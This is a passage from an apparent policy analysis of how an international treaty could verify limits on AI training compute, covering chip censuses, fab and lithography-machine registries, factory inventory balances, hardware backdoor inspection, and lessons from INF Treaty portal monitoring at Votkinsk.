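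The number of chips needed also depends on the number format. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. An H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, about twice its 16-bit speed, so reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year would take about 16,000 H100s instead of 31,700. A treaty would have to say whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

Better training methods have a larger effect over time, because they reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the parties would therefore have to keep lowering the cap. If the computation needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, the number of H100s required would drop from 31,700 to below the satellite limit in just over a year, and to about 1,200 after three years. If it fell tenfold a year, 32 chips would be enough after three years. At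 either of these hypothetical rates, a search method good enough for today's threshold could become useless during the life of a treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose studying whether restrictions such as bans on some research could slow the decline. Slowing it would protect the search for hidden chips, but the Verifier would also have to monitor research, which leaves far less physical evidence than a data center.

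### A census and a recall

Scher and Thiergart would first count the chips already in use, using the declarations and inspections of the standard registry scheme. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power would be the obvious place to start.

The Verifier could compare the census results with sales and customs records, as investigators did with Megaspeed's chips. It would need to allow for wide margins of error. Epoch AI reports that most of its confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, because chipmakers don't consistently disclose how many they sell. Manufacturers' records should be much better. Smuggled chips would be the most likely to go undeclared, since declaring them could expose the owner to punishment. The parties might offer an amnesty to anyone who declared them by a deadline.

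Once inspectors have found the chips, owners could send them back for added protection. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. But a recall would also miss any chips the census missed.

The Verifier would depend mainly on people to find the rest. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that these methods have strong precedent and can test many kinds of claims. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protections for whistleblowers, and four include human intelligence or interviews. An informant only needs to know that a site exists to report it, whatever the site's power draw or cooling.

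### Waiting for old chips to matter less

Chips the census misses will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power if production keeps growing. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth shows little sign of stopping suddenly. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

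If the total stock also grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, of which about 30 million will be new. The table treats everything sold by then as old and shows roughly how long it would take for old chips to become a small part of the total:

| Chip sales after 2026 | Old chips are 10 percent of the total | Old chips are 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
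| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Grow by half each year | 4.4 years | 10 years |
| Stay at the 2026 level | 15 years | 165 years |

The first row is the most favorable to a treaty, but it is perhaps the least likely outcome if a treaty is in force. Two of the eight proposals would cap chip production, which would keep the old chips important for longer. If production stopped entirely, their share would not fall.

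Even if the census missed only 1 percent of the 50 million chips, the missing chips could together reach 10^27 FLOP in 23 days and 10^25 FLOP in under six hours. Under a fixed cap, the parties would therefore have to wait for those chips to wear out.

Nobody knows how long it would take for the chips already sold to go out of service. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact lifetime is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. The wait also starts again whenever a new chip leaves a factory without being recorded.

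## Identifying the factories that make frontier chips

The surest way to keep unrecorded chips out of circulation is to count chips at the factory. Every scheme described so far depends on that count or on another check there. Random sampling, sealed lists and gateways all need a total number of chips from a source other than the Prover. Logging firmware, FlexHEG and location checks work only on chips that carry them, so somebody has to confirm that every new chip is equipped. Scher and Thiergart conclude that both of their methods for locating chips, inspections and on-chip checks, rely on a secure supply chain.

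### From wafer to finished chip

Producing an AI chip involves at least three kinds of factory. One is the fab, which coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, uses a lithography machine to project part of the circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface, and repeats this for dozens of layers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus the light through a film of water, print coarser patterns. A fab can get finer patterns from them by exposing the same layer several times (multipatterning).

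Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant then mounts the processor die and several HBM stacks on a thin slice of silicon that connects them. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. Before the wafer is cut, technicians test the dies and machines write an identifier to each one. Technicians test the finished chip again after packaging.

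| Stage | Main firms | Concentration | Main sites outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips | 4 for TSMC: Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung and Arizona |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | These three make nearly all of it | About 6, including Icheon and Pyeongtaek in South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with contractors such as ASE and Amkor | No rival matches TSMC's scale or yield | About 5 for TSMC, including Taichung and Chiayi |
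| Final testing | Contractors such as KYEC and ASE | Less concentrated | Mostly in Taiwan |

The 90 percent figure comes from the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the concentration in memory and packaging. The site counts are approximate and are based on the companies' public announcements.

The Verifier can count chips at several stages of production and compare the totals. An H100 uses five HBM stacks, so if memory makers shipped 5 million stacks for chips of that type, packaging plants could have finished at most a million chips. A fab that reported only 800,000 dies would have to explain the difference. The check is weaker for Chinese chips because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei supplements HBM with slower kinds of memory.

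### Counting the fabs

Scher and Thiergart's figure of fewer than 20 facilities for cutting-edge AI chips dates from 2024. A rough count for late 2026, based on company announcements and press reports, includes fabs that are running, starting up or due to open this year. It covers processes of the 5-nanometer generation or better outside China, and of the 7-nanometer generation or better in China. (These are names for generations of technology, and no part of the chip need be that size.)

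| Operator | Sites |
|---|---|
| TSMC | 4 |
| Samsung (Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek and Taylor, Texas) | 3 |
| Intel (Oregon, Arizona and Ireland) | 3 |
| Rapidus, a Japanese startup with a pilot line in Chitose | 1 |
| SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker | 1 or 2 |
| Hua Hong, the second largest | 1 |
| Fabs dedicated to Huawei's AI chips | 3 |
| Pilot lines at two other firms linked to Huawei | 0 to 2 |
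| Total | 16 to 19 |

The figure therefore still holds, but barely. Several of these sites could make AI chips but make few or none. Adding older 7-nanometer lines outside China, such as those that made Nvidia's A100, could bring the total to 20 or more. A treaty with a fixed cap would need to include those lines, because enough old chips can carry out a prohibited run.

The total also depends on what counts as one fab. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers. They work as a single fab, but US regulators treat them as two, and only one is on the US list of restricted companies. TSMC's complex in Tainan has several buildings that would each count as a fab elsewhere. An inspector would have to define a site by where wafers can travel, since a definition based on legal ownership would let an operator move wafers to a neighboring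 building that the treaty doesn't cover.

The parties would have to draw up their own list of factories, because commercial databases alone would not be enough. The OECD warns that these databases are inconsistent with one another, often lack details of a factory's technology, and cover some countries incompletely.

### TSMC's known sites

TSMC is the easier case. Its fabs are few, very large and publicly known, and most are in Taiwan, outside the control of both Washington and Beijing. Neither government could quietly order the company to falsify its count, as each might do with a fab on its own territory. The Arizona fab is an exception, and China would presumably want its own inspectors there. China also claims Taiwan, so the parties would need a way for Taiwan to admit inspectors without appearing to settle its status.

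A Verifier can know where a fab is and still lose track of its output. Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies for its Ascend AI chips despite export controls, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by The Decoder. If each die were roughly a third as fast as an H100, which is only a rough assumption, together they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about twelve days. The fab was known but the real customer was hidden, so the Verifier would need sales records as well as production records.

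### Conflicting estimates of Chinese production

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or better by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. In February 2026, Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* relayed a figure of fewer than 20,000 for the whole country, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cited an estimate from the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for everything from 28 nanometers down, which also implies far fewer 7-nanometer wafers than SemiAnalysis expected.

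Some of the disagreement may come from comparing capacity with actual output. But even a small error matters to a Verifier. Suppose a wafer yields 20 working AI dies, each a third as fast as an H100:

| Run completed in a year (FLOP) | Dies needed | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 95,000 | 4,800 |
| 10^26 | 9,500 | 480 |
| 10^25 | 950 | 48 |
| 10^24 | 95 | 5 |

Even at the lowest estimate of 20,000 wafers a month, China could make the dies for a 10^27 FLOP training run in about a week. The two estimates for early 2026 differ by at least 25,000 wafers a month, which is enough to make the dies for five such runs. Outside estimates therefore help decide which sites belong on the list, but they cannot replace a count at the fab.

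Production is also spreading to more companies. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says Hua Hong is expected to make several thousand 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with TSMC's roughly 1.3 million a month across all its processes. In August 2025, TrendForce (2025) cited a Financial Times report that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of that year and two more in 2026. At full capacity, the three could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time of the report. TrendForce also names two Huawei-linked companies in southern China. PengXinWei is a base for chip research and pilot production, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies is aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nanometers. Their sites may be among the three dedicated fabs, so the count above allows for zero to two extra sites.

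Analysts also disagree about how well China's best process suits large chips. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor and found that SMIC's N+3 process packs circuits about as densely as TSMC's 6-nanometer generation. SMIC does this without EUV machines, but needs much more multipatterning. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that low yields will keep N+3 from being viable for data-center chips, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. But *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that SMIC has already run tens of thousands of wafers of Huawei's AI dies on N+3 and the process before it. Even if low yields made production unprofitable, a state that wanted a secret cluster could pay for the wasted wafers.

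Memory limits China more tightly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and that with only Chinese-made HBM it could stay near 1 percent through 2028. If Nvidia produced 10 million H100-equivalents, 4 percent would be 400,000, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Huawei's output, though small by commercial standards, is therefore large compared with any proposed cap. Huawei has announced its own HBM, developed with the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, so inspections should cover CXMT's plants too.

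The same article cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. If SMIC started 10,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips, about 80,000 would be in production at any time, and diverting 4,800 would remove 6 percent of them. The Verifier would have to track unfinished wafers between factories for most of a year before it could check the count of finished chips against the wafers started.

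### China's lithography machines

China could expand this production much faster with more lithography machines. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, but export controls have kept EUV machines out. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese chipmakers were still aggressively buying advanced DUV machines because the controls banned sales only to particular companies. Some restricted companies could also get US equipment through substitutes that were not yet on the list.

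China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines, as The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026. The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that took over engineering teams from two earlier Chinese efforts, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys around 130 immersion systems in a typical year. The Chinese machine can reportedly print 7-nanometer chips with multipatterning, but nobody has shown it in public or disclosed its speed. The 2026 machines will go to fabs for testing, and delayed parts from Japan have limited their number.

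EUV is much further off. James reports that a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen produces EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that in October the startup Langdao Silex presented a prototype light source and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. The prototype's reported performance was far below commercial requirements, and a light source is only one part of an EUV machine.

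Forecasts for Chinese EUV seem to conflict partly because they refer to different events:

| Source of the forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | First chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People who spoke to Reuters about the project | First chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial version of its light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Experts cited by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Doubtful before 2036 |
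| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 5-nanometer chips | 2037 to 2044 |

To get its range, the AI Futures Project starts with the dates when China reached stages comparable to ASML's and adds the time ASML and its customers then needed. The same method gives 2032 to 2038 for large-scale 7-nanometer production with Chinese DUV machines. China could move faster because ASML has already shown which approach works, and because former ASML employees have joined the Chinese effort. Increasingly capable AI could also speed up simulation, software and experiments, so a schedule based on decades of human engineering may well be too slow. The AI Futures Project treats this possible speedup as a large source of uncertainty.

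The Verifier should worry about Chinese EUV machines well before anyone sells chips made with them. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. A machine that constantly breaks down and wastes most of its wafers is useless to a company competing with TSMC, but it might still make the few thousand wafers that a secret program needs.

### Whether a state could hide a fab

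Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a covert fab today, because such a fab is too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. A large modern fab draws on the order of 100 megawatts, uses tens of thousands of cubic meters of ultrapure water a day, and needs steady deliveries of special gases and chemicals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists undeclared chip factories among the things that satellites could detect from their appearance and heat.

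Those signs depend on scale, however, and 4,800 wafers is a very small output. A fab that spread them over a year would start 400 a month, less than 1 percent of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity. Its equipment might draw only a few megawatts, although its air handling and water treatment would not shrink in proportion. Satellite images alone might not distinguish it from an ordinary factory. The people and machines a fab needs are better evidence that a secret one is infeasible.

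Engineers learn to run an advanced process by working on one, and only a few companies can teach them. The AI Futures Project credits much of SMIC's rise to a chief executive who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and to the engineers he brought with him. A secret fab would have to recruit similar people, and their former colleagues might notice where they went. The Shenzhen laboratory is one example of how hard such a project is to conceal. The wider EUV program employs more than 3,000 researchers, and Reuters described the prototype in December 2025, less than a year after its completion. Projects that stayed secret, however, would be missing from the record.

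Equipment used to be the biggest obstacle to building a secret fab. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) reports that equipment makes up as much as 80 percent of the cost of building a fab, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90 percent of the equipment market in 2020. The obstacle is shrinking, though. James reports that Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The domestic share was above 40 percent for etching and deposition but only 18 percent for lithography, mostly for packaging and older kinds of chips. Lithography equipment would still be the hardest part of a secret fab for China to supply.

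A secret fab with EUV machines looks infeasible while ASML is the only supplier. A small secret 7-nanometer fab in China is unlikely but harder to rule out, because China has the DUV machines and people experienced in using them. The fab would also need a supply of HBM and a packaging plant that inspectors didn't know about, or a way to pass its dies off as part of a declared fab's output. A state would probably find it easier to hide an extra production line inside a known fab, where deliveries, power use and engineers would attract no attention.

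### Registering the machines

Aarne and Petrie propose registering some types of chipmaking equipment and inspecting them at random. Doing this for lithography machines would help because a new fab cannot start without them. ASML could report the serial number and destination of every machine it ships, and owners would then report each sale, move or disposal. If inspectors found a machine missing from its fab, they would have warning of a secret fab before it made any chips.

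But the register would have to be nearly complete. Suppose each 7-nanometer wafer passes through an immersion machine 50 times, and one machine averages 100 passes an hour, less than a third of the rated speed of ASML's fastest. That machine could complete 72,000 passes a month, enough for 1,440 wafers, and reach 4,800 wafers in a little over three months. A real fab would also need other equipment and spare capacity for breakdowns, but two or three missing machines out of the 180 China imported would still be a serious problem.

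Old machines are the main gap. They change hands through dealers, and the builders of the Shenzhen prototype reportedly used parts from older ASML machines and bought other components through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. An owner could also move a machine and report that it had been taken apart for spares. The parties would need an initial census of machines, like the one for chips. It should be much more reliable than a count of chips, which fit in a briefcase, because a lithography machine fills a room and needs expert maintenance.

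Maintenance records could help locate the machines, since the engineers who service them know where they are. But the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban the servicing of immersion DUV machines already installed at five leading Chinese companies. James reports that those companies have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the gray market. If ASML's staff stopped visiting, outsiders would lose one of their best sources of information about where the machines are and whether they work.

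New Chinese machines would not appear in ASML's records. With five this year and perhaps 20 next year, there would be few enough to register each one easily at Aishengna's factory if China let inspectors in. Until then, Japanese suppliers' sales of critical parts would give an independent check on the number of machines. This check will disappear if China learns to make the parts itself.

Electron-beam machines draw a circuit point by point without a lithography scanner. They are far too slow to make AI chips in volume, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. But breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP could take as few as five wafers of chips, which would make volume production unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs become feasible as the cap falls, and propose tracking equipment for that reason. They argue that a secret fab would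 still be easier to find than a secret data center able to break the same cap. Their argument is convincing for low caps, where the data center might be a single rack. At 10^27 FLOP, the data center would need tens of megawatts, so it might be easier to spot than a small fab.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the parties halt production at any fab whose output inspectors cannot track, a rule they take from the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The threat of a halt gives an operator a strong reason to cooperate, but it works only on fabs that the Verifier knows about.

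### Dozens of sites in place of thousands

A list of fabs, memory plants and packaging plants is itself a registry, but it would be much shorter than a registry of data centers. The 16 to 19 fabs, about six HBM sites outside China, and TSMC's five packaging sites add up to about 30. Contractors and Chinese memory and packaging plants might bring the total to around 40. A data center registry could have to cover hundreds of large sites, or more than 10,000 sites if it included small ones.

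Fabs are as vulnerable to missiles as data centers and take years to replace, but the shorter list would also give a military planner less new information, because the addresses of the largest fabs, including TSMC's, are already public.

China would give up more than the United States. Its companies have reason to obscure who owns and supplies their fabs, because a fab that Washington links to Huawei or SMIC can lose access to foreign equipment. If China declared the three Huawei fabs and the pilot lines to inspectors, US officials could use that information to choose their next sanctions targets. Beijing would probably want a promise that nobody would use the declarations to enforce export controls. An American president would find that hard to promise while Congress is trying to tighten those controls.

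## Inspecting a chip factory

Inspectors at a chip factory need to find out how many AI chips left it and whether each one follows the agreed design. A factory could pass one check and fail the other, for instance by recording every chip it makes but building a backdoor into some of them.

### From wafers started to chips shipped

The count begins as a balance, like a warehouse inventory. Over a month, every wafer in the fab should appear in it:

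wafers in progress at the start + wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers in progress at the end

Each finished wafer has a fixed number of dies, so inspectors can extend the balance from wafers to dies. Technicians test each die, send those that pass to a packaging plant and discard the rest. The packaging plant ruins a few of the dies it receives, and its records should match the fab's.

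The uncertain number is the yield, the share of dies that pass. It can be very low when a process is new, and it rises as engineers fix the causes of defects, so inspectors can't calculate it from outside. A fab that wanted to hide chips could report a lower yield than it achieved. In this hypothetical month, each wafer has 60 large dies, the true yield is 65 percent, and the fab reports 60 percent:

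| Stage | True number | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wafers scrapped during processing | 300 | 300 |
| Dies tested | 582,000 | 582,000 |
| Dies that passed | 378,300 | 349,200 |
| Dies that failed | 203,700 | 232,800 |

The false report hides 29,100 working dies. Even if packaging ruined 2 percent of them, the rest could perform about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, assuming each is as fast as an H100 and runs at 40 percent of full speed. The report looks plausible because 60 percent is a believable yield.

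Inspectors don't have to judge the yield if the fab has to hand over its failed dies. This fab would owe them 232,800 but have only 203,700, so it would have to make up the difference with fakes. One in eight of the dies it handed over would then be fake, and a random check of 35 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Small thefts are harder to catch. If the fab hid only 100 dies, inspectors would have to check about 4,600 for a 90 percent chance of finding a fake.

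The inspectors should also watch factory staff destroy the failed dies, because many of them partly work and a state building a secret cluster might accept dies that no customer would buy. Chipmakers routinely switch off the faulty parts of a large die and sell the rest. Even an H100 has only 132 of its 144 processing units switched on.

A fab could also make AI wafers without declaring them. A few companies, led by Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco, sell most of the world's blank wafers, and their records show how many each fab bought. But the same blank can become phone processors or AI chips, and a fab that makes both could label an AI wafer as a phone wafer. Inspectors therefore have to account for every wafer in the fab, including those the treaty doesn't limit.

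Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where inspectors have to estimate how much is dissolved in tanks of acid. Inspectors can count dies one by one, and each die should have its own ID. Fabs already hold much of the necessary data. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry trade association SEMI, describes a digital record that follows a device from raw wafer to finished product, with independent audits. The weak point is linking such records across companies. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, several industry groups have defined how to tie chip IDs to factory data, but implementation has been "spotty, at best."

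### What a 1 percent error costs

An inventory that is 99 percent accurate sounds good, but it would not be good enough for a training cap. Suppose inspectors lose track of 1 percent of 20 million chips, and a state runs the missing ones together for 30 days at 40 percent of full speed:

200,000 chips × 30 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 20 times a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The same chips would pass 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap in the treaty proposals, in about 145 days. The next table shows how few missing chips would be enough to reach each cap in a year at the same 40 percent:

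| Cap (FLOP) | Missing chips needed | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 0.4% |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10^25 | 790 | 0.004% |
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.0004% |

The errors also add up over time. If factories make the equivalent of another 30 million H100s in a year, a 1 percent error in that year's count adds 300,000 to the number missing. A very accurate factory count can therefore support a high cap by itself, but a low cap leaves almost no room for mistakes, so the Verifier would need other ways to find a small cluster.

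### Monitoring the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile factories without going inside. The treaty banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) cites it as a case where new ways of verifying missiles made an agreement politically possible.

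A factory in Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains, had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history, the two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. The United States worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister. Both missiles were mobile, and mobile missiles are hard to find once they leave the factory. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) gives this as the reason for monitoring production, and it applies equally well to chips.

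From July 1988, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other side's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Inspectors could patrol the fence and check departing vehicles but could not enter either plant.

The Votkinsk factory declared any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before it reached the gate. Inspectors weighed and measured the vehicle and ignored anything too small to hold one. If the vehicle contained a missile, they measured the canister from outside, then sent the railcar through an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the missile's second stage. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and an SS-25's was 3.07 meters, so inspectors could identify the missile from this measurement.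 Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside, but the missile stayed in place. The rest of the missile's design and everything that happened in the plant remained secret.

Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging the missiles, but the X-ray machine, CargoScan, still caused a crisis. In February 1990 the Americans declared it ready, and the Soviets disagreed. Lifflander (2015), who was an inspector at the plant, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal. When a railcar came out on March 1, the two sides watched over it together for more than a week. On March 9 the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request, and the inspectors saw three stages, as an SS-25 should have. The railcar then left without a scan,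 as did two others that day. Experts from both countries met at the plant and settled the remaining disputes, and scanning was under way by the end of the month.

Chip inspectors could face the same dispute over any instrument they installed. At Votkinsk, the two sides could fall back on the right to open a canister while they argued about the machine. A chip agreement would need a similar fallback, such as jointly opening a random sample of sealed boxes.

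The INF inspections ended on May 31, 2001, when their 13-year term ran out. By then a second treaty, START, had also given the Americans the right to monitor Votkinsk. According to a US Defense Threat Reduction Agency fact sheet, *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, START did not allow X-ray imaging, but inspectors recorded a unique identifier on every missile that left. That is closer to what counting chips requires. Russia had a matching right at a plant in Promontory, Utah, but lost it in April 2001 because the United States had stopped making the missile assembled there.

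From then on, only Russia had foreign inspectors at a missile factory's gate, which gave it a reason to want them gone. The last American inspectors left on December 4, 2009, a day before START expired. The United States had pushed for an extension and Russia had refused, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The Washington Times (2009) reported that Democrats in Washington blamed an earlier, unpublished understanding between the Bush administration and Moscow. The next treaty, New START, had no permanent gate inspectors. It only required each side to report within 48 hours when a missile left a factory, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*.

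### Why chips are harder to count at a gate

Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything smaller than a missile, but inspectors at a chip factory could not exempt any item because of its size. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that hold 25 wafers each. With 60 dies per wafer and a 65 percent yield, one carrier holds about 975 working dies, more than enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of full speed. An employee could carry dozens of loose dies in a coat pocket.

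Under the INF Treaty, a single SS-20 at the Votkinsk gate would have been a violation. AI chips would remain legal, so inspectors would have to count them all correctly. Votkinsk was also a final assembly plant, where the finished missile came out of one gate, whereas an AI chip passes through a fab, a packaging plant and a test site, often owned by different companies. The packaging plant is the nearest equivalent to Votkinsk, because a processor die is first joined to its memory there. But if inspectors watched only the packaging plants they knew about, they would miss any dies a fab sent elsewhere.

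Some of the Votkinsk methods could work for wafers. A standard 300-millimeter wafer weighs about 128 grams, so inspectors could count the wafers in a sealed carrier by weighing it. A camera too coarse to show circuits could show the grid where the dies will be cut apart. A wafer holds about 60 H100-sized dies or several hundred phone processors, so the grid would distinguish most AI wafers from phone wafers without revealing either design, much as CargoScan measured one stage of a missile. A state could get around the camera by building its AI chips from many small dies, so inspectors would still need to test some of the wafers that appear to hold phone processors.

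### Checking that each chip follows the design

A gate count can't show what a chip does. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed oversight for the part that matters most to their scheme, FlexHEG's guarantee processor. An international body, the member states or both would carry it out:

| Measure | Attack it makes harder |
|---|---|
| International staff authorize any change of design on the production machines | Switching the line to an altered design |
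| Each bloc keeps a representative on site, backed by cameras and staff background checks | Tampering with machines |
| Someone other than the manufacturer tests every processor | Passing a faulty chip |
| Processors go to randomly chosen test sites | Steering bad chips to a corrupt tester |
| Components travel in tamper-evident packaging | Swapping parts in transit |
| Specialists examine about 1 finished device in 1,000 | Adding a backdoor that routine tests miss |
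| Each buyer receives a random mix of devices | Collecting the bad devices after sale |
| A trusted facility destroys failed devices | Removing working chips as scrap |

The random steps are cheap and make cheating much harder. Suppose there are four test sites and a cheater controls one. Each bad processor has a one in four chance of being sent to that site, so the chance that ten all go there is about one in a million.

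The specialists would run unusual inputs through the sampled devices, check that they disable themselves when someone tampers with them, and take detailed images of the circuits to compare with the design. If a share p of all devices goes into the sample and n devices are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad device is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, this is 63 percent. The next table applies the formula to the number of H100s that could reach each cap in a year at full speed:

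| Bad devices | Cap they could reach (FLOP) | Chance at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10^24 | 3% | 28% |
| 317 | 10^25 | 27% | 96% |
| 3,170 | 10^26 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 31,700 | 10^27 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Allocating devices to buyers at random improves these odds. A cheater who buys 20 percent of the output would receive only about a fifth of the bad devices. To end up with 317, it would have to plant about 1,585, which raises the chance of catching at least one from 27 to 80 percent. The other buyers would receive about 1,268 bad devices and might discover the flaw themselves. Random allocation does not help if a state's factories sell only to its own companies, as may be the case for Huawei's chips.

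Inspectors could still sample a bad device without recognizing it. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If specialists imaged one in ten of them, and only imaging could expose the backdoor, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad devices would fall from 63 percent to less than 10 percent.

The most powerful ways of examining a chip seem to destroy it, according to *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a forum run by Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research organization. A chip tested this way can't go to a customer, so the result is only evidence about the rest of the batch. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* also raises the questions of what trustworthy blueprint to compare the chip with and why a buyer should believe someone else's examination. A published design for the guarantee processor would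 answer the first question, and laboratories in rival countries could answer the second by examining separate random samples. Neither answer works for the AI chip itself unless its designer shows inspectors the layout.

Images can also miss a backdoor that a factory creates by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. Such a change would normally require different masks, the patterned plates through which a lithography machine projects the circuit, so inspectors might catch it by checking the masks before production and locking them away between uses. This would also be a practical way to lock the machines to one design, as Aarne and Petrie propose.

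Chip designers can't prevent factory backdoors alone. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested more than 60 chip layouts against four kinds of backdoor that a factory could insert. Every defense then available left the designs open to attack, and some did nothing. The study measured defenses in the layout, such as leaving no spare room for extra circuits. It did not evaluate inspections of the finished chip, but the weaknesses it found are a good reason to use inspections as well as layout defenses.

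Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version of their oversight would make production harder to attack than some other part of the system. That seems right for an attack that needs thousands of devices, since a cheater would have to corrupt the machines, the random routing and a test site without anyone noticing. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the oversight procedures, giving independent researchers random devices to attack, and paying outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the process. Keeping the procedures secret would add little protection, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway.

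### Matching the scrutiny to the chip

Nobody could afford to check every component in a data center this closely. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) trace possible attacks on a chip from design through manufacture and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage.

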